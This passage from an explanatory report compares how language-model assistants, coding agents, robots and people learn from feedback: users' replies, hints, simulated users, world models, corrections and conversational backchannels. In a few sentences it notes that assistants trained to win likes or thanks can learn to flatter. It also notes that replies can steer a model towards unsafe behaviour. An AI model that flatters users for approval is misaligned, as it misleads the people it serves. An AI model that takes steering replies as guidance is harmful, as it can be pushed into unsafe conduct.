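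| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |

The one clear decline was in maths and coding for the smaller Qwen model. Two versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters also improved, by 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. The researchers report no margins of error, so these changes of around a point could be due to chance. Qwen3-4B gained much more, 8.2 points, but the researchers chose the learning rate on that model and then applied it to the others, which may have favoured Qwen3-4B.

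The method worked better with selected conversations but didn't require them. With 14,000 random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose to 50.7, but its maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

Imitating the GPT answers in the logs can't explain the models' gains. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Shuffling the replies between conversations would show how much of the improvement depends on what each user wrote.

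#### Adapting to one person

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model could adapt to a single user. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries, and a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly text commented on each one. The judge preferred the adapted model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 comments and more than 95% after 200. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 comments, the model soon adapted to the new ones. In another test, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

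These conditions were favourable. The simulated user commented on style every time, which real users seldom do. In the summary test, the same language model played both the user and the judge. As the judge, it was instructed to ignore factual correctness, so a model that became more casual and less accurate could have scored just as well.

Adapting to one person also requires separate weights, or at least a separate adapter, for that person. If the developer trains a shared model on the formal email, other users may get formal emails they didn't want.

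#### The theory behind the method

The paper includes an argument that self-distillation raises the user's hidden reward $r(x,y)$. It rests on two assumptions, which Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge are idealised. Users choose replies with probabilities that rise exponentially with the reward of each reply. And the model treats a reply as evidence in the way Bayes' rule prescribes:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{answer}\mid\text{context, reply})}{\pi(\text{answer}\mid\text{context})}\propto P(\text{reply}\mid\text{context, answer}).$$

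The average advantage of a whole answer is then $r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$, where $Z$ is a normalising term. But $Z$ also depends on the answer, so the answer with the highest advantage may not have the highest reward.

The question about water shows a more serious problem with the second assumption. A user is more likely to reply "I said YES or NO only" after an answer with extra words than after a plain "YES". By Bayes' rule, the complaint is therefore evidence that the answer had extra words, so the formula would make "YES, water is wet." more likely. The method avoids this in practice because the prompt tells the model to use the reply as a guide to a better answer, rather than guess which answer the user was replying to. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theory does.

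In practice, the method depends on the model interpreting the reply correctly. If a customer thanks an agent for a booking it never made, nothing in the reply reveals the failure. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the reply, to guide how the model interprets the feedback.

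### Hints inside long tasks

A coding agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone judges the result. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* explains that one bad step, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, has little effect on the final reward. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added a method it calls "targeted RL with textual feedback".

If the agent tried to open the sales table with a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor would add a hint to the model's context suggesting better available tools, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Pueding's explainer, *Cursor Composer 2.5*, describes the next step as on-policy distillation. The model's predictions with the hint become the target for its predictions without it, so the model learns to choose an existing tool without a hint.

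The hint serves the same purpose as the user's reply in self-distillation, but it applies at one point in the task instead of to a whole answer. The model also learns from the outcome, through the ordinary reward for the complete task.

The method requires a way to locate the error and identify a better choice. That is easy when the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, because the software returns an error message and has a list of the available tools. It is much harder when a design decision causes trouble 200 steps later, and a wrong hint would teach the model a wrong step just as precisely. Cursor also changed the training in several other ways, so Composer 2.5's overall performance doesn't show how much the hints contributed.

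These hints came from Cursor's training process. A user's correction could in principle serve as the same kind of hint, especially if the user interrupts the agent right after a mistake.

### Simulated users

If real replies are too scarce, a developer can have a language model play the user. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides eight environments with simulated users, including travel booking, customer service, persuasion and a guessing game. The agent can talk with the simulated user, search for information or submit an answer. In most of the environments, fixed rules determine whether the agent has made progress. The simulated user supplies information, but its thanking the agent doesn't count as success.

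The agent receives rewards during the conversation, which raises the problem of credit assignment again. In the guessing game, a good question earns nothing itself but makes the right guess possible later. When each turn received only its own immediate reward, training collapsed. It worked best to give all turns in a conversation the same reward and to score the whole conversation with

$$R=\sum_{j=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-1}r_j,$$

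where $r_j$ is the reward at turn $j$ and $\gamma$ is at most 1. With $\gamma=0.8$, for example, a success at turn 2 counts 0.8 and the same success at turn 6 counts about 0.33. This favours agents that don't waste the user's time.

Qian and colleagues trained models on five of the eight environments and kept three for testing. Before reinforcement learning, they first trained the models on example conversations by GPT-4o, and this stage was important. Qwen3-4B's average score across all eight environments rose from 0.29 to 0.53, higher than GPT-4o's 0.44.

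That average exaggerates how well the skills transferred. Nearly half of the test tasks were travel bookings, which the model had practised. The guessing game and the search questions were new to it. Its successes rose from 20 to 25 out of 41 in the game, and from 107 to 108 out of 125 on the search questions.

In the guessing game, the trained model had 25 successes with GPT-4o as the simulated user and 32 with human participants. GPT-4o typically answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while people treated the task as a cooperative game and offered extra clues. Simulated users can therefore be less helpful than real ones, although people with a deadline may be less patient than participants in a game.

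### Why the results conflict

Liu and colleagues found that complaints often made rewrites worse than fresh answers, while Jin and colleagues found that complaints helped. The two studies differ in almost every part of the procedure.

| | Who improved the answers | How the model learned | Judge of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model | Imitating every rewrite | GPT-4, without a persona |
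| Jin and colleagues | The model being trained | Filtered pairs of rewrite and original | o3 with the user's persona, and GPT-4 Turbo without it |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | The same model, given the reply | An advantage for each token | GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1, without a persona, and fixed tests |

A user's complaint adds less when the teacher model is strong, because the teacher's first answer may already avoid the fault. A weak model that revises its own answers can gain more from a complaint, but is also more likely to misunderstand it. Filtering removes many of these failed revisions, and Jin and colleagues found that it accounted for most of the improvement. Liu and colleagues trained their model to imitate the preferred answers, but Jin and colleagues found that learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers worked better.

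The judge and the test determine whether satisfying a complaint counts as an improvement. A vegan recipe is better for the person who wanted one, but a judge given only the words "pasta recipe" may rate it worse. Both studies fit the idea that users' replies help most with what a particular person wants, and less with questions that already state every requirement.

Scores are hard to compare across papers. Before any extra training, the same Llama 3.1 model scored 33.1 on AlpacaEval in the WildReward study and 20.9 in Meta's. On Arena-Hard, it scored 55.7 and 21.3 respectively. These gaps are larger than most of the improvements from users' replies, so only comparisons within a study are informative. Meta's comparison of training with and without the complaint comes closest to isolating the replies' contribution, which was about one point or less on the general tests.

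## What is continuous in the feedback of robots and animals

A user's reply to an answer may come after a minute, after a day or not at all. A robot arm learning to push a plug into a socket receives new readings many times a second from its cameras, joint sensors and force sensors. Nearly all of these readings are observations, which show where the plug is and how hard it presses against the rim, but not whether the attempt is going well. An evaluation may arrive only once per attempt, when the plug is in or the time runs out. Animals learn under similar conditions. A dog in training sees, hears and smells continuously but gets a treat only occasionally.

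Robots therefore have a very large advantage over assistants in observations and a smaller one in evaluations. The value of the observations depends on how much a robot can learn between evaluations.

### Predicting the next reading

A robot can learn from observations without any reward by trying to predict them. At time $t$ it has a reading $x_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. A model $f_\theta$ predicts the next reading, the robot compares the prediction with the reading that arrives, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error:

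$$L(\theta)=\lVert f_\theta(x_t,a_t)-x_{t+1}\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the model predicts that a push will move the plug forward by 2 mm, but the plug has hit the rim and doesn't move. The squared error is $2^2=4$, and after training on enough such errors, the model predicts the collision. Every reading supplies a target, as every token does in pretraining. A model trained this way is called a *world model* and predicts what would happen after a given action. It can predict whether an action will make the plug fall or go in, but the robot still needs a goal or a reward to choose between the two.

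Squared error works badly when several futures are possible. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the lowest average error is the point in the middle, where the ball never goes. With camera pictures, the predicted image is a blur. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives the example of a camera panning across a room, where a model can't predict what will come into view.

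*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses why text is easier to predict than video. A language model can assign a probability to each of a finite number of words, but nobody knows how to do this for all possible video frames. Yann LeCun's alternative, JEPA, trains an encoder to convert each picture into a more abstract representation, which can leave out unpredictable details, and a predictor to work on those representations. JEPA can fail through collapse, in which the encoder produces the same output for every picture, making the predictions perfect but useless.

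#### DayDreamer

Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, showed early on that a world model could speed up learning on real robots. Their model also predicts representations instead of pictures. It has four parts:

- an encoder that combines all the sensor readings into a compact state
- a dynamics network that predicts the next state from the current state and the action
- a decoder that reconstructs the readings from the state, which provides a detailed training signal
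- a network that predicts the reward

While the robot moves, a second process trains these networks on stored readings. The policy then trains on thousands of 16-step sequences generated by the world model. The four-legged robot in the study acted 20 times a second, so each sequence covered only 0.8 seconds. Another network, the critic, estimates the reward beyond the end of each sequence.

The four-legged robot started on its back. It rolled over within five minutes, could stand about 20 minutes later and walked after an hour, or 72,000 control steps. An established algorithm without a world model learned to roll over in that time but not to stand or walk. When the researchers began pushing the robot with a pole, it took about ten minutes to learn to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. The published learning curve comes from a single run, so it doesn't show how reliably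 the robot learns.

A robot arm had a reward that was harder to learn from. It earned 1 point for grasping a ball, lost 1 for dropping it back into the same bin and earned 10 for placing it in the other bin. Progress was slow for the first two hours, but after eight hours the arm moved 2.5 balls a minute, close to the rate of a person controlling it with a joystick. Two algorithms without a world model learned only to pick up balls and drop them again. But on a small wheeled robot, an algorithm without a world model did about as well as DayDreamer.

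The researchers trained a second arm near a window after dark. Its performance collapsed at sunrise, when light streaked across the camera image, and recovered after about five more hours of training. Assistants mostly keep the same weights during use, so they can't adapt this way.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats DayDreamer as an early example of its kind, alongside newer systems such as V-JEPA 2, which is based on LeCun's approach. *CheckVLA* (2026) uses a world model for another purpose, to check a mobile robot's actions during a long task.

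### Where robots get their evaluations

#### Formulas and success classifiers

Engineers can write a reward by hand if the sensors measure what the engineers care about. For the walking robot, Wu and colleagues added up five terms: an upright body, three terms for the position of the hips, shoulders and knees, and forward speed. Each term counted only while the previous ones were at least 0.7, so the robot earned reward for turning over long before it could walk. This evaluation is dense, with a new score at every step, but it was possible only because the researchers knew the stages in advance and could calculate them from the robot's sensors, whereas nobody has a comparable formula for a good sales chart.

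For tasks such as inserting a plug, researchers can train a *success classifier* to recognise the finished state in camera images. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that uses one for most of its tasks. An operator typically moves the arm by remote control for about five minutes to collect 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these examples is usually more than 95% accurate. The reward is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise. The classifier can check every image, but a long series of expected zeros has very little entropy.

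HIL-SERL spreads this one verdict over the attempt by learning a function $Q(s,a)$, which predicts the future reward after action $a$ in situation $s$. Training reduces the error

$$\Big(Q(s,a)-\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Suppose a successful insertion earns 1. The estimate for the last movement then rises towards 1, the estimate for the movement before it towards $\gamma$, then $\gamma^2$, and so on back to the start. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a situation 100 steps from success is worth about 0.37 and one 50 steps away about 0.61, so the robot also learns to be quick.

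Dense observation makes this solution to the credit assignment problem possible. The robot meets nearly the same plug and socket hundreds of times, and its sensors record how each attempt differed. Users' requests to an assistant vary far more, and most answers get no rating from which the assistant could learn such estimates.

#### Corrections during the movement

A success-or-failure signal doesn't help a robot that never succeeds, so in HIL-SERL a person records 20 to 30 demonstrations and then watches the robot practise. When the arm gets stuck or is about to go wrong, the person uses a 3D mouse to move it to a better position, then hands back control. The robot stores each correction both as an example and as ordinary experience. Corrections are frequent at first and fall to zero as the policy improves.

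The table compares four ways of training the robot on two of the tasks.

| Training | Memory card inserted | Car dashboard assembled |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human examples | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% |
| Imitation of demonstrations and a similar amount of corrections | 29% | 41% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% |

The robot needed both the corrections and the verdicts. The corrections showed it what to do in situations where its own policy failed, which demonstrations of smooth insertions rarely cover. The verdicts let it improve on its teacher. Across 12 tasks, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of each, while imitation averaged 49.7%. It was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6. For picking up a loose USB connector and plugging it in, success rose from 26% to 100%.

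Training took between one and two and a half hours for most tasks, and six hours for fitting a timing belt. The memory card task took an hour and a half. Even if every attempt had taken 4.8 seconds, as with the finished policy, the robot would have received only about 1,100 verdicts in that hour and a half.

Corrections can also mislead the robot. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly guiding it all the way to success, because its value estimates then become too high. The robot would count the person's successes as evidence of its own chances of succeeding.

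HIL-SERL learned each task separately, with a new classifier and new demonstrations. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises this line of work for applying reinforcement learning to an entire task without dividing it into stages, and for not explicitly addressing changes in what the cameras see. Newer methods still use human help. For example, *ReF-HIL* (2026) begins each of its five real-world tasks with 20 demonstrations and adds corrections during practice.

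In *π∗0.6*, the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) applied the combination to a general-purpose model that takes in pictures and written instructions and outputs movements. Its method, RECAP, collects the robot's own attempts and human corrections during real use, estimates the advantage of the actions, and gives the model this estimate as an extra input. The model can therefore also learn from bad actions, as examples of low advantage. The company reports that the trained robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso, and that on some of the hardest tasks RECAP more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

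#### Approval while the robot acts

People can also train a robot by signalling approval or disapproval as it moves, much as they train dogs. TAMER, an early method, treats each signal as a rating of an action in a given situation. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), TAMER fits a function to these ratings by minimising the squared error, and assumes that a rating depends only on the action's quality. The robot then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

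*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. They watched it make the trip three times and rated every step from −50 to 50. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. Its first two trips differed between groups, but on the third it always took a safe detour.

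| Dog's first two trips | Mean rating of the same step on the third trip | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Through the forbidden squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| By the safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| By the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the dog's detour when it improved on the dog's usual behaviour and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of the learner's usual behaviour. A detour worth 0.6 should therefore receive +0.3 if the dog's usual behaviour is worth 0.3, and −0.3 if it is worth 0.9. The fit is imperfect, because people punished a dog that merely repeated its detour, which should have received a rating near zero. They probably also compared the detour with the best route.

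COACH, the researchers' own method, uses each signal directly as the advantage in a policy gradient. If a trainer stops praising a behaviour that has become routine, COACH does not change that behaviour, while TAMER may unlearn it. People take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react to an event, and the small wheeled robot in the study made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so 6 to 24 decisions passed before a signal arrived. COACH therefore assigns the signal to a decision a fixed number of steps earlier and spreads some of it over the decisions before that.

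*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the trainer's signals are advantages. The paper proposed a variant and proved that it converges for three types of feedback.

If users judge assistants in the same relative way, ratings of one model will be hard to apply to the next. An answer that earned a thumbs-up in 2023 might disappoint someone used to a 2026 model. A reward model trained on both years' ratings, without information about which assistant each user was used to, would treat this change in expectations as noise.

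### One hour of a robot and one hour of an assistant

Suppose that in one hour a robot arm takes 50 readings a second and makes one attempt a minute, while an assistant sends one user 30 answers of 300 tokens each. The table uses the 0.1% rate of Love reactions at Meta and the earlier estimate that a fifth to a third of follow-up messages contain feedback.

| In one hour | Robot arm | Assistant with one user |
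|---|---|---|
| Observations | 180,000 readings | At most 30 replies |
| Explicit evaluations | About 60 success labels | 0.03 reactions |
| Implicit evaluations | None, unless a person intervenes | At most 6 to 10 replies with feedback |

The robot has at least 6,000 times as many observations and about 2,000 times as many explicit evaluations. But if replies that contain feedback count as evaluations, it has only six to ten times as many evaluations.

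An assistant can also serve many people at once. It would need 6,000 such conversations to get as many replies as the robot gets readings (180,000), and 2,000 to get as many reactions as the robot gets labels (60). In an hour, a million conversations would produce up to 30 million replies and about 30,000 reactions. A company with 1,000 robots would get 180 million readings and 60,000 labels in the same time, but far more people talk to assistants than work beside robots.

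Most of the robot's 50 readings in a second are nearly identical, while 50 replies from 50 people may concern 50 different problems. But the robot's readings form an unbroken sequence, and each one shows what followed the last action. A million conversations are a million short sequences, and most of them end before the user has shown the chart to anyone. Serving more users gives a developer more of these sequences but doesn't make them longer.

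### The case for streams of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI needs longer sequences of experience. They expect progress from human data to slow, because models have used up or will soon use up most of the high-quality sources, and because human data contain no discoveries that people haven't made. They propose agents that learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. A health agent, for example, could track a user's sleep and exercise and adjust its advice based on the results.

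Their central distinction is between a *grounded reward*, which measures the consequences of an action, and *prejudgement*, in which an expert rates the action before anyone knows its consequences. A contractor who picks the better of two cake recipes is prejudging them, while a user who bakes the cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward. By this standard, much user feedback is also prejudgement, since people often thank an assistant for a recipe before trying it.

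Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from mathematics. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through trial and error, using a program that checks definitively whether a proof is correct. For other fields, Silver and Sutton list profit, visits and likes among the possible grounded signals. Meta's chatbot is an example of what can happen when a model learns to get more likes.

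They answer this by proposing a separate network that would combine many signals into a reward according to the user's goal. The user's satisfaction would correct that network when it went wrong, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of automatic learning. But the arrangement then relies on that small amount of feedback, which is rare, polite and often mistaken. It would work best where users can eventually see the result, as with the cake.

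*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply to the essay, agrees that agents need contact with the world but objects that reward is only one part of experience. People also learn from what others tell them. When a user says "Label the y-axis", that instruction is part of the assistant's experience, and the assistant could infer it from a falling reward only after many failed charts. Silver and Sutton count human interaction as part of an agent's experience, so the disagreement is mainly about whether to reduce that interaction to a number.

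### A child's eyes and a library of text

LeCun's case for learning from the physical world rests partly on a comparison of quantities. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as putting the training text of a large language model at about $10^{14}$ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerve carries about a megabyte per second:

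$$16{,}000\times 3{,}600\times 10^6 \approx 5.8\times10^{13}\ \text{bytes}.$$

LeCun rounds this to $10^{14}$, so a small child has seen about as much data as the model was trained on. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

The estimate for the eyes is uncertain. Other estimates of what the optic nerve carries range from about 1 to 10 megabits per second, which would give between $7\times10^{12}$ and $7\times10^{13}$ bytes. Redundancy is a more serious problem. A child who looks at a bedroom wall for ten minutes receives 600 megabytes by LeCun's count and learns almost nothing after the first few seconds. Text is also redundant, but much less so. The number of bytes is therefore a poor measure of how much either learner could find out.

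Text also records what other people have observed. "Glass breaks if you drop it" takes 27 bytes and summarises many observations, and astronomy books contain measurements that no child could make. People who are blind from birth receive no visual data and still learn to speak and reason. They do have touch, hearing and movement, so their example is evidence against the importance of visual data but not of having a body. Writers tend to leave out what every reader already knows from having a body, such as how a plug feels when it catches on the rim.

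The comparison looks very different when restricted to language. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay, calculates that a child hearing 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear about 105 million words by the age of four, and says that even this is a great overestimate. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens are more than 50,000 times as many. Children clearly learn more from each word than language models. The reason could be what children sense while hearing the words, their ability to act and ask questions, or abilities that evolution has built into the brain. Counting bytes can't distinguish between these explanations.

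LeCun's conclusion is also about training on text alone. Many current assistants learn from pictures as well, and some developers train them on the results of running code.

### Predicting the user's next message

In his lecture slides, Sutton summarises one step in AI's development as "to know is to predict experience". An assistant's experience consists largely of what users write, so it could learn by predicting their messages, as a robot learns by predicting its sensor readings. Developers could apply the ordinary pretraining loss to the user's reply, without labelling whether the user was pleased. When they train on example answers, they often leave the user's words out of the loss. A language model can give each possible next token its own probability, so it avoids the blurring that affects a robot's predicted pictures.

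#### What current models write as the user

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, tested whether models have learned to do this anyway. They had 11 open models answer questions in mathematics, science and instruction-following, then added the marker that opens a user's turn and had the same model write that turn. Another language model judged whether the turn was a genuine follow-up, one that reacted to something specific in the conversation. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with people's ($\kappa$ = 0.73).

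Models that answered more accurately did not write better follow-ups. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school maths rose from 42% for the smallest model to 97% for the largest, but at most 1% of the follow-ups were genuine at any size. When they failed, Qwen models usually repeated the user's original question, OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly copied the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 often wrote planning notes.

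Those results come from always choosing the most probable token. When the researchers instead sampled from the model's full range of predictions, the rate of genuine follow-ups from the Qwen model with 27 billion weights rose from 0% to 22% on school maths and from 1.5% to 36% on difficult science questions. Cutting off the end of an answer also raised the rate for some models. GLM-4.7's rose from 1% to 55% on school maths, typically because the simulated user asked for the rest.

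These rates probably understate what the models can predict. The judge counted an empty message as a failure, but silence may be the best prediction. A person who gets the correct answer to a maths problem often has nothing to add, and two thirds of the conversations in LMSYS have no follow-up. Real replies are also varied. If a hundred different sensible replies each have a probability of 0.5% and repeating the question has 1%, the most probable output is a repetition, even though the sensible replies have a combined probability of 50%. A better test would measure how much probability the models give to the messages that real users wrote next, which the study doesn't do.

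#### Whether prediction would improve the answers

Shekkizhar and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to collaborate better over several turns. They used about 5,000 examples based on maths problems and never trained it on the user's turns.

| Training | School maths correct | Genuine follow-ups, instructions | Genuine follow-ups, health conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 1.0% | 36.7% |
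| Example answers | 40.3% | 48.0% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 10.0% | 46.5% |

Learning to be a better partner made the model better at writing the other side of the conversation, though the version trained on example answers became much worse at maths. A developer would want to know whether, conversely, training a model to predict users' messages improves its answers, but this experiment didn't test that.

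Learning to predict users' replies could help an assistant. To predict "label the y-axis", a model has to detect that the label is missing. It could then draft several charts, predict the reply to each and send the one least likely to need a correction, much as DayDreamer's policy practises on imagined movements. Silver and Sutton similarly suggest that a health agent's world model might predict the agent's future dialogue with the user. Meta's BlenderBot already chose replies by their predicted effect on the user, and the results depended heavily on which effect the researchers chose. Developers would still have to decide which replies an assistant should try to get, because one that aims for thanks could learn to flatter.

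Unlike a sensor reading, a user's message may also fail to reveal a mistake because the user shares it. When a robot wrongly predicts that a plug will slide in, the next force reading reveals the mistake, whether or not anyone is watching. But if an assistant wrongly believes that it has cancelled a flight, the customer may believe it too. The best prediction of the customer's next message is then "thank you", so a "thank you" produces almost no prediction error and leaves the mistake uncorrected.

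## Feedback during an answer: live speech and working tools

Someone explaining a sales chart to a colleague across a table gets feedback before the explanation is over. The colleague frowns at the unlabelled axis, and the speaker adds, "That's in thousands of euros." An assistant that answers in text can't see a frown, and it finishes its whole answer before the user can respond. Voice assistants that listen while they talk and coding assistants that run their own programs also lack bodies, but they do get feedback in the middle of a task. They therefore help to show how much of the missing feedback is due to lacking a body and how much is due to taking turns in text.

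### How listeners help a speaker

People in conversation rely on *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they share. The psychologist Herbert Clark called the process of building it *grounding*. Speakers check that the other person has understood well enough to go on, and listeners show whether they have. Listeners do much of this through *backchannels*, short signals such as "mm-hm", a nod or a frown while someone else is speaking.

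Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000), in *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, divided listeners' responses into two kinds. A generic response, such as "mm-hm", fits almost any story. A specific response fits only what the speaker is saying at that moment, such as a look of fear when a stranger in the story orders the narrator into his car. A specific response can also be a phrase. One narrator said that he had foolishly climbed a cliff "instead of", the listener supplied "going up the road", and the narrator finished his sentence with those words.

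In two experiments, one stranger told another about a close call. In the first, with 39 pairs, some listeners worked out how many days were left until Christmas while the narrator talked. In the second, with 24 pairs, half of the listeners counted words beginning with "t" without the narrator knowing, pressing a hidden button for each one. This kept them watching the narrator and listening closely, but they couldn't follow the meaning.

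| | Attentive, first experiment | Counting days | Attentive, second experiment | Counting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic responses per minute | 13.3 | 6.1 | 8.9 | about 7 |
| Specific responses per minute | 3.8 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.08 |
| Faults in the story's ending (0 to 3) | 0.7 | 1.75 | 0.4 | 2.25 |

In the first experiment, raters who read only plot summaries judged the stories told to distracted listeners to be as good as the others. But the narrators with distracted listeners told their stories less well, scoring 2.15 out of 5 for delivery compared with 3.1, and the endings were affected most. In the second experiment, a logger described how a falling tree had clipped his foot, and his listener gave a slight nod and a smile. The logger then lost his fluency, rambled about the job and explained the danger again.

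Because Bavelas and colleagues assigned the listeners at random, we can be fairly confident that the distraction harmed the stories. We can be less certain that the lack of specific responses caused the harm. A dull ending also gives a listener less to react to, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the listener's effect on the story from the story's effect on the listener. *The Distracted Ear*, a later study of 30 pairs, found that narration was better when ordinary listeners gave more specific responses, but that is also a correlation.

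The attentive listeners in the first experiment responded about every 3.5 seconds. *FLM-Audio* (2025), which describes a speech model, reports that a second of speech corresponds to only three or four text tokens, so a 300-token answer would take 75 to 100 seconds to say aloud. At the rates in the two experiments, an attentive listener would respond roughly 14 to 29 times during that answer, while a user reading it in a chat sends at most one follow-up message.

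### People stop signalling when nothing happens

Listeners may behave differently with a machine. Buschmeier and Kopp (2018), in *Communicative Listener Feedback in Human–Agent Interaction*, tested this with an animated figure that read out calendar appointments, which 36 participants had to remember. There were three versions, with 12 participants each:

- The attentive version estimated from the listener's signals how well they were following. It could repeat an appointment or add detail, and when it needed a signal it paused, looked at the listener or said "okay?".
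- The second version ignored all signals and asked after every item whether to repeat it or continue.
- The third version ignored all signals and simply went on.

A hidden person watched the participant and entered each nod or "mm-hm" into the software. The experiment therefore tests how people behave when an agent responds well to these signals, but it doesn't test whether a machine could recognise them.

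The median participant gave 1.93 signals per item to the attentive version, 0.41 to the one that always asked and 0.56 to the one that simply continued. (The paper gives a mean of 0.1 for the version that always asked, which can't be right if half of the participants were at 0.41 or above.) The pauses and glances explain part of the difference, but participants still gave the attentive version 0.91 unprompted signals per item, more than the average of 0.65 for the version that simply continued. Buschmeier and Kopp conclude that the other participants noticed that their signals had no effect and stopped giving them.

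Participants also found the attentive version more helpful when they had trouble understanding. *Efficient communication through attentive speaking*, a summary of the same work, reports that this version took less time than one that always asked, but more than one that never adapted.

Of the 734 signals in the recordings, 40% were head movements alone, and the rest included something audible. This suggests that a voice assistant without a camera could still receive more than half of these signals, while a text chat receives none. People might also say more aloud when they know that nobody can see them.

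If people give feedback only when it makes a difference, some of the silence in typed chats may be because feedback there changes so little. A thumbs-down, for example, doesn't improve the answer on the screen. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people exchanged messages with GPT-4.1 to match puzzle pieces. They asked for clarification less and less over time, and the researchers suspect this was because the model didn't build on their questions. People can also ask fewer questions because they and their partner understand each other better, so the decline alone doesn't show that the model's behavior caused it.

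### How often language models check

An assistant could make up for missing nods by asking questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured how often language models do this. They took real dialogues from emotional support, language teaching and fundraising, and had a model write its own version of each of the expert's messages, given the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled three grounding acts: asking for more detail, acknowledging what the other person said, and clarifying what they meant. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act than the human expert's. The table covers emotional support.

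| Share of messages | Human | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Mistral, example answers | Mistral, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for more detail | 27.9% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Only acknowledges | 12.9% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifies | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that training on people's preferences reduces grounding. This is plausible because a judge comparing two single replies may prefer one that attempts the task to one that asks a question. But the two Mistral columns support the conclusion only for requests for detail, and the model gave more acknowledgements after preference training.

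Logs of real use show a similar imbalance. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) labelled conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users asked the language models for clarification in 6% of their messages, and the models asked users in 2% of theirs. The paper's summary therefore describes models as three times less likely to clarify than humans. However, the paper also used MultiWOZ for comparison, a collection of conversations in which a person plays an assistant and helps with tasks such as bookings. Those people also asked for clarification in only 2% of their messages, so the low rate may reflect the role of an assistant more than a failing of language models.

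The models gave users more than they had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants in MultiWOZ. Users corrected a model or reworded their request in about 23% of messages, compared with 7% when a person was helping them. MultiWOZ has simpler tasks, which probably accounts for part of this. Corrections and rewordings also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, 12% of conversations opened with one, and after one such message the chance that the next would be another was 30%.

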